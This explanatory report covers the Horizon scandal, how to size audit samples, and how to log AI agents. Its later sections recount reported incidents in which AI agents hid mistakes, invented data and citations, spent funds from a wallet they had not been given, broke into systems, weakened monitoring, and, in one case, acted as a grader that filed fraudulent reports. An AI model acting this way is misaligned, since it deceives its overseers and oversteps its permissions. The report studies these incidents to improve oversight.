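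These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market or in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

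Six months is short compared with how long errors took to surface in earlier cases. Outside lawyers noticed the problem with Australia's cancelled payments 17 months after the law changed. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the first 11 months of records by then. Wells Fargo took eight years to correct the last known error in its mortgage tool.

Keeping personal data longer has risks, but an organization could delete the sensitive inputs after a while and keep the version, threshold, output and legal basis. The July regulation also lets the Commission's AI Office order some companies to retain the data and documents it needs to check their compliance, but such an order can't restore logs a company has already deleted.

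### Horizon: records that did not stop false claims

The British Post Office had access to detailed records of its accounting software and still made false claims about it for years. From about 2000, the Horizon system, supplied by what is now Fujitsu, kept the accounts of thousands of branches. Subpostmasters, who run most of these branches as independent businesses, counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much there should be. If a branch held £11,000 and Horizon's figure was £15,000, the Post Office could demand the £4,000 difference from the subpostmaster. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Its staff usually treated Horizon's figure as correct, so the software in effect decided how much money was missing.

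In the first report of the public inquiry, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version of Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

Fujitsu kept an archive of branch transactions, and the Post Office could ask for extracts. It often didn't, perhaps partly because it had to pay for any beyond an annual allowance. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed the convictions of 42 people who had worked in branches. In many of these cases, the court saw no sign that the Post Office had obtained the archived data before prosecuting. It quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42.

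Fujitsu's engineers also recorded faults as they found them, noting the causes and the branches affected. Mr Justice Fraser drew heavily on these records in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, his High Court judgment of December 2019. He compared the Post Office's position to insisting that the earth is flat, and concluded that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

The Post Office had known some of this long before. Fraser's judgment includes notes of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff about a bug that made a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. The notes list possible harm to ongoing court cases as one risk of the bug becoming widely known.

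The archive could also be misleading. Fujitsu staff were able to insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. Fraser found that in the first version of Horizon, some of these transactions could look as if the subpostmaster had entered them. Even an investigator who read the archived data carefully might have blamed the wrong person. A log has to record who acted, not just whose account or branch the action appears under.

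In 2013 the Post Office's outside lawyers advised it to collect all reports of Horizon problems through a weekly conference call. Simon Clarke, one of those lawyers, wrote soon afterward that he had heard of an instruction to destroy the minutes of these calls. The Court of Appeal discusses his advice in *Hamilton*. His account is stronger evidence of deliberate ignorance than most of the other cases offer, because it concerns an attempt to keep a record from existing.

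More logging would probably not have changed much at the Post Office, but a rule requiring it to obtain the archived data and share it with subpostmasters before demanding money from them might have. Subpostmasters had a strong motive to look for errors, but the reports available in their branches often did not let them find the cause of a shortfall.

### How many decisions to check

Few organizations can read every record in a large log, so they usually check a random sample. Suppose 1% of an agency's decisions are wrong, and its checkers review 50 at random and recognize every error they see. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the checkers have about a 39% chance of finding at least one error.

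| Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

If an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1% are wrong, it treats 1,000 people wrongly, yet a sample of 50 decisions will most likely contain no errors. Even 300 decisions may be too few to measure the error rate rather than just detect that errors exist. Three errors in 300 suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

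Checkers also miss some errors. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that checkers recognize and *n* the number of decisions they check, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e* × *c*)ⁿ. When 1% of decisions are wrong, checkers who recognize half of the errors have a 78% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300, compared with 95% for checkers who recognize them all.

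If the checkers apply the wrong standard, *c* is zero, and so is the chance of finding an error. The housing agency's checkers could pass all 240 closures in a month because each one followed the coded rule, even though every one was unlawful. Australia's quality checks missed the unlawful cancellations for this reason. Checking a larger sample against the same rule would not help, but a lawyer could find the error by comparing a single closed claim with the statute. An agency should therefore have some of its sampled cases checked against the law.

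A sample is also limited to what the log contains. A sample of refusals would have missed the homeowners Wells Fargo never offered to help, so the bank would have needed to sample from all customers in foreclosure.

### When one decision runs through several systems

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other software, so it can produce far more log entries than a scorecard does. Suppose the housing agency uses an agent to chase missing documents. For each claim, the agent reads emails, searches the document store, sends reminders, updates the claims system, and closes the claim or leaves it open. If it takes 150 logged actions per claim and handles 200 claims a day, it adds 30,000 entries every day. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 83 hours to read one day's log.

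The entries would also be spread across the email system, document store and claims system, each of which records only its own part. If the agent works through an officer's account, the claims system will show that the officer closed the claim, much as Horizon could attribute transactions made by Fujitsu to a subpostmaster.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) suggests giving agents digital credentials that identify them and link them to the person they act for and the permissions that person has given them. If every system recorded the agent's identifier with each action, an investigator could join the separate logs into one history. The identifier would help establish whose authority the agent acted on, but not why it took a particular action, such as closing a claim.

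*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public data on harmful incidents is not enough to explain them, because it leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. The paper recommends that developers and users of agents keep activity logs and make them available to investigators.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents and two more that companies shared anonymously. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. METR found that public materials often contained very little information about an incident, which made it harder to judge. The catalogue collects only known cases, so it does not show how often agents misbehave.

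### Explanations that may be false

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Developers call this text a chain of thought, and it can give an auditor an incomplete or misleading explanation of the agent's decision.

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes several examples that OpenAI described in September 2026. One model repeatedly left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked". Another failed to find earnings figures for a California county and invented them. A third had solved a problem by itself but needed a web citation for the answer, so it uploaded a file and cited that. An auditor who only checked that the citation led somewhere would have found nothing wrong.

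The written reasoning can still be valuable evidence. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that made a payment on 26 June 2026 from a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. The model had first questioned in writing whether it had permission, and later reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This explains the agent's mistake more clearly than a payment record would. But the payment record is better evidence that money moved, so an investigator should compare the agent's account with records from the systems it acted on.

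Agents have also weakened the monitoring meant to detect their misconduct, so an organization should keep its logs where the agent cannot change them.

### How late OpenAI noticed and reported incidents

OpenAI discovered the cryptocurrency payment in September, more than two months after its model generated text expressing doubts. Most of the 19 incidents on the company's disclosure page in mid-October dated from May or June, and OpenAI noticed or disclosed them only months later.

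Outsiders found some of what OpenAI's agents had done through other organizations' records. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's August report on that breach disclosed that agents had also broken into the company's own systems and sometimes tried to conceal what they did, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The report did not disclose that agents had been leaving messages on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In early September, researchers announced that they had found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

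OpenAI already knew about the wiki and said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Fortune (2026) reports that other researchers traced agents through Vanderbilt University's public web statistics, where the agents' requests had exposed search queries and one user's access key.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behavior. The framework is voluntary, and no US law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. According to Fortune (2026), the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but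 would not say when.

The volume of records may explain some of the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. That number includes any unexpected behavior under review, harmful or not.

Companies use other AI models to read logs that people cannot, but these models make mistakes too. In June an OpenAI model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the model's responses correct. On 6 October a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

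OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all traffic from evaluations and reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behavior. This implies that some of that traffic had gone unmonitored. The company also offers monitoring to customers who build agents with its models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. A customer who relies on it could estimate how much it misses by having people read a random sample of the records it did not flag.
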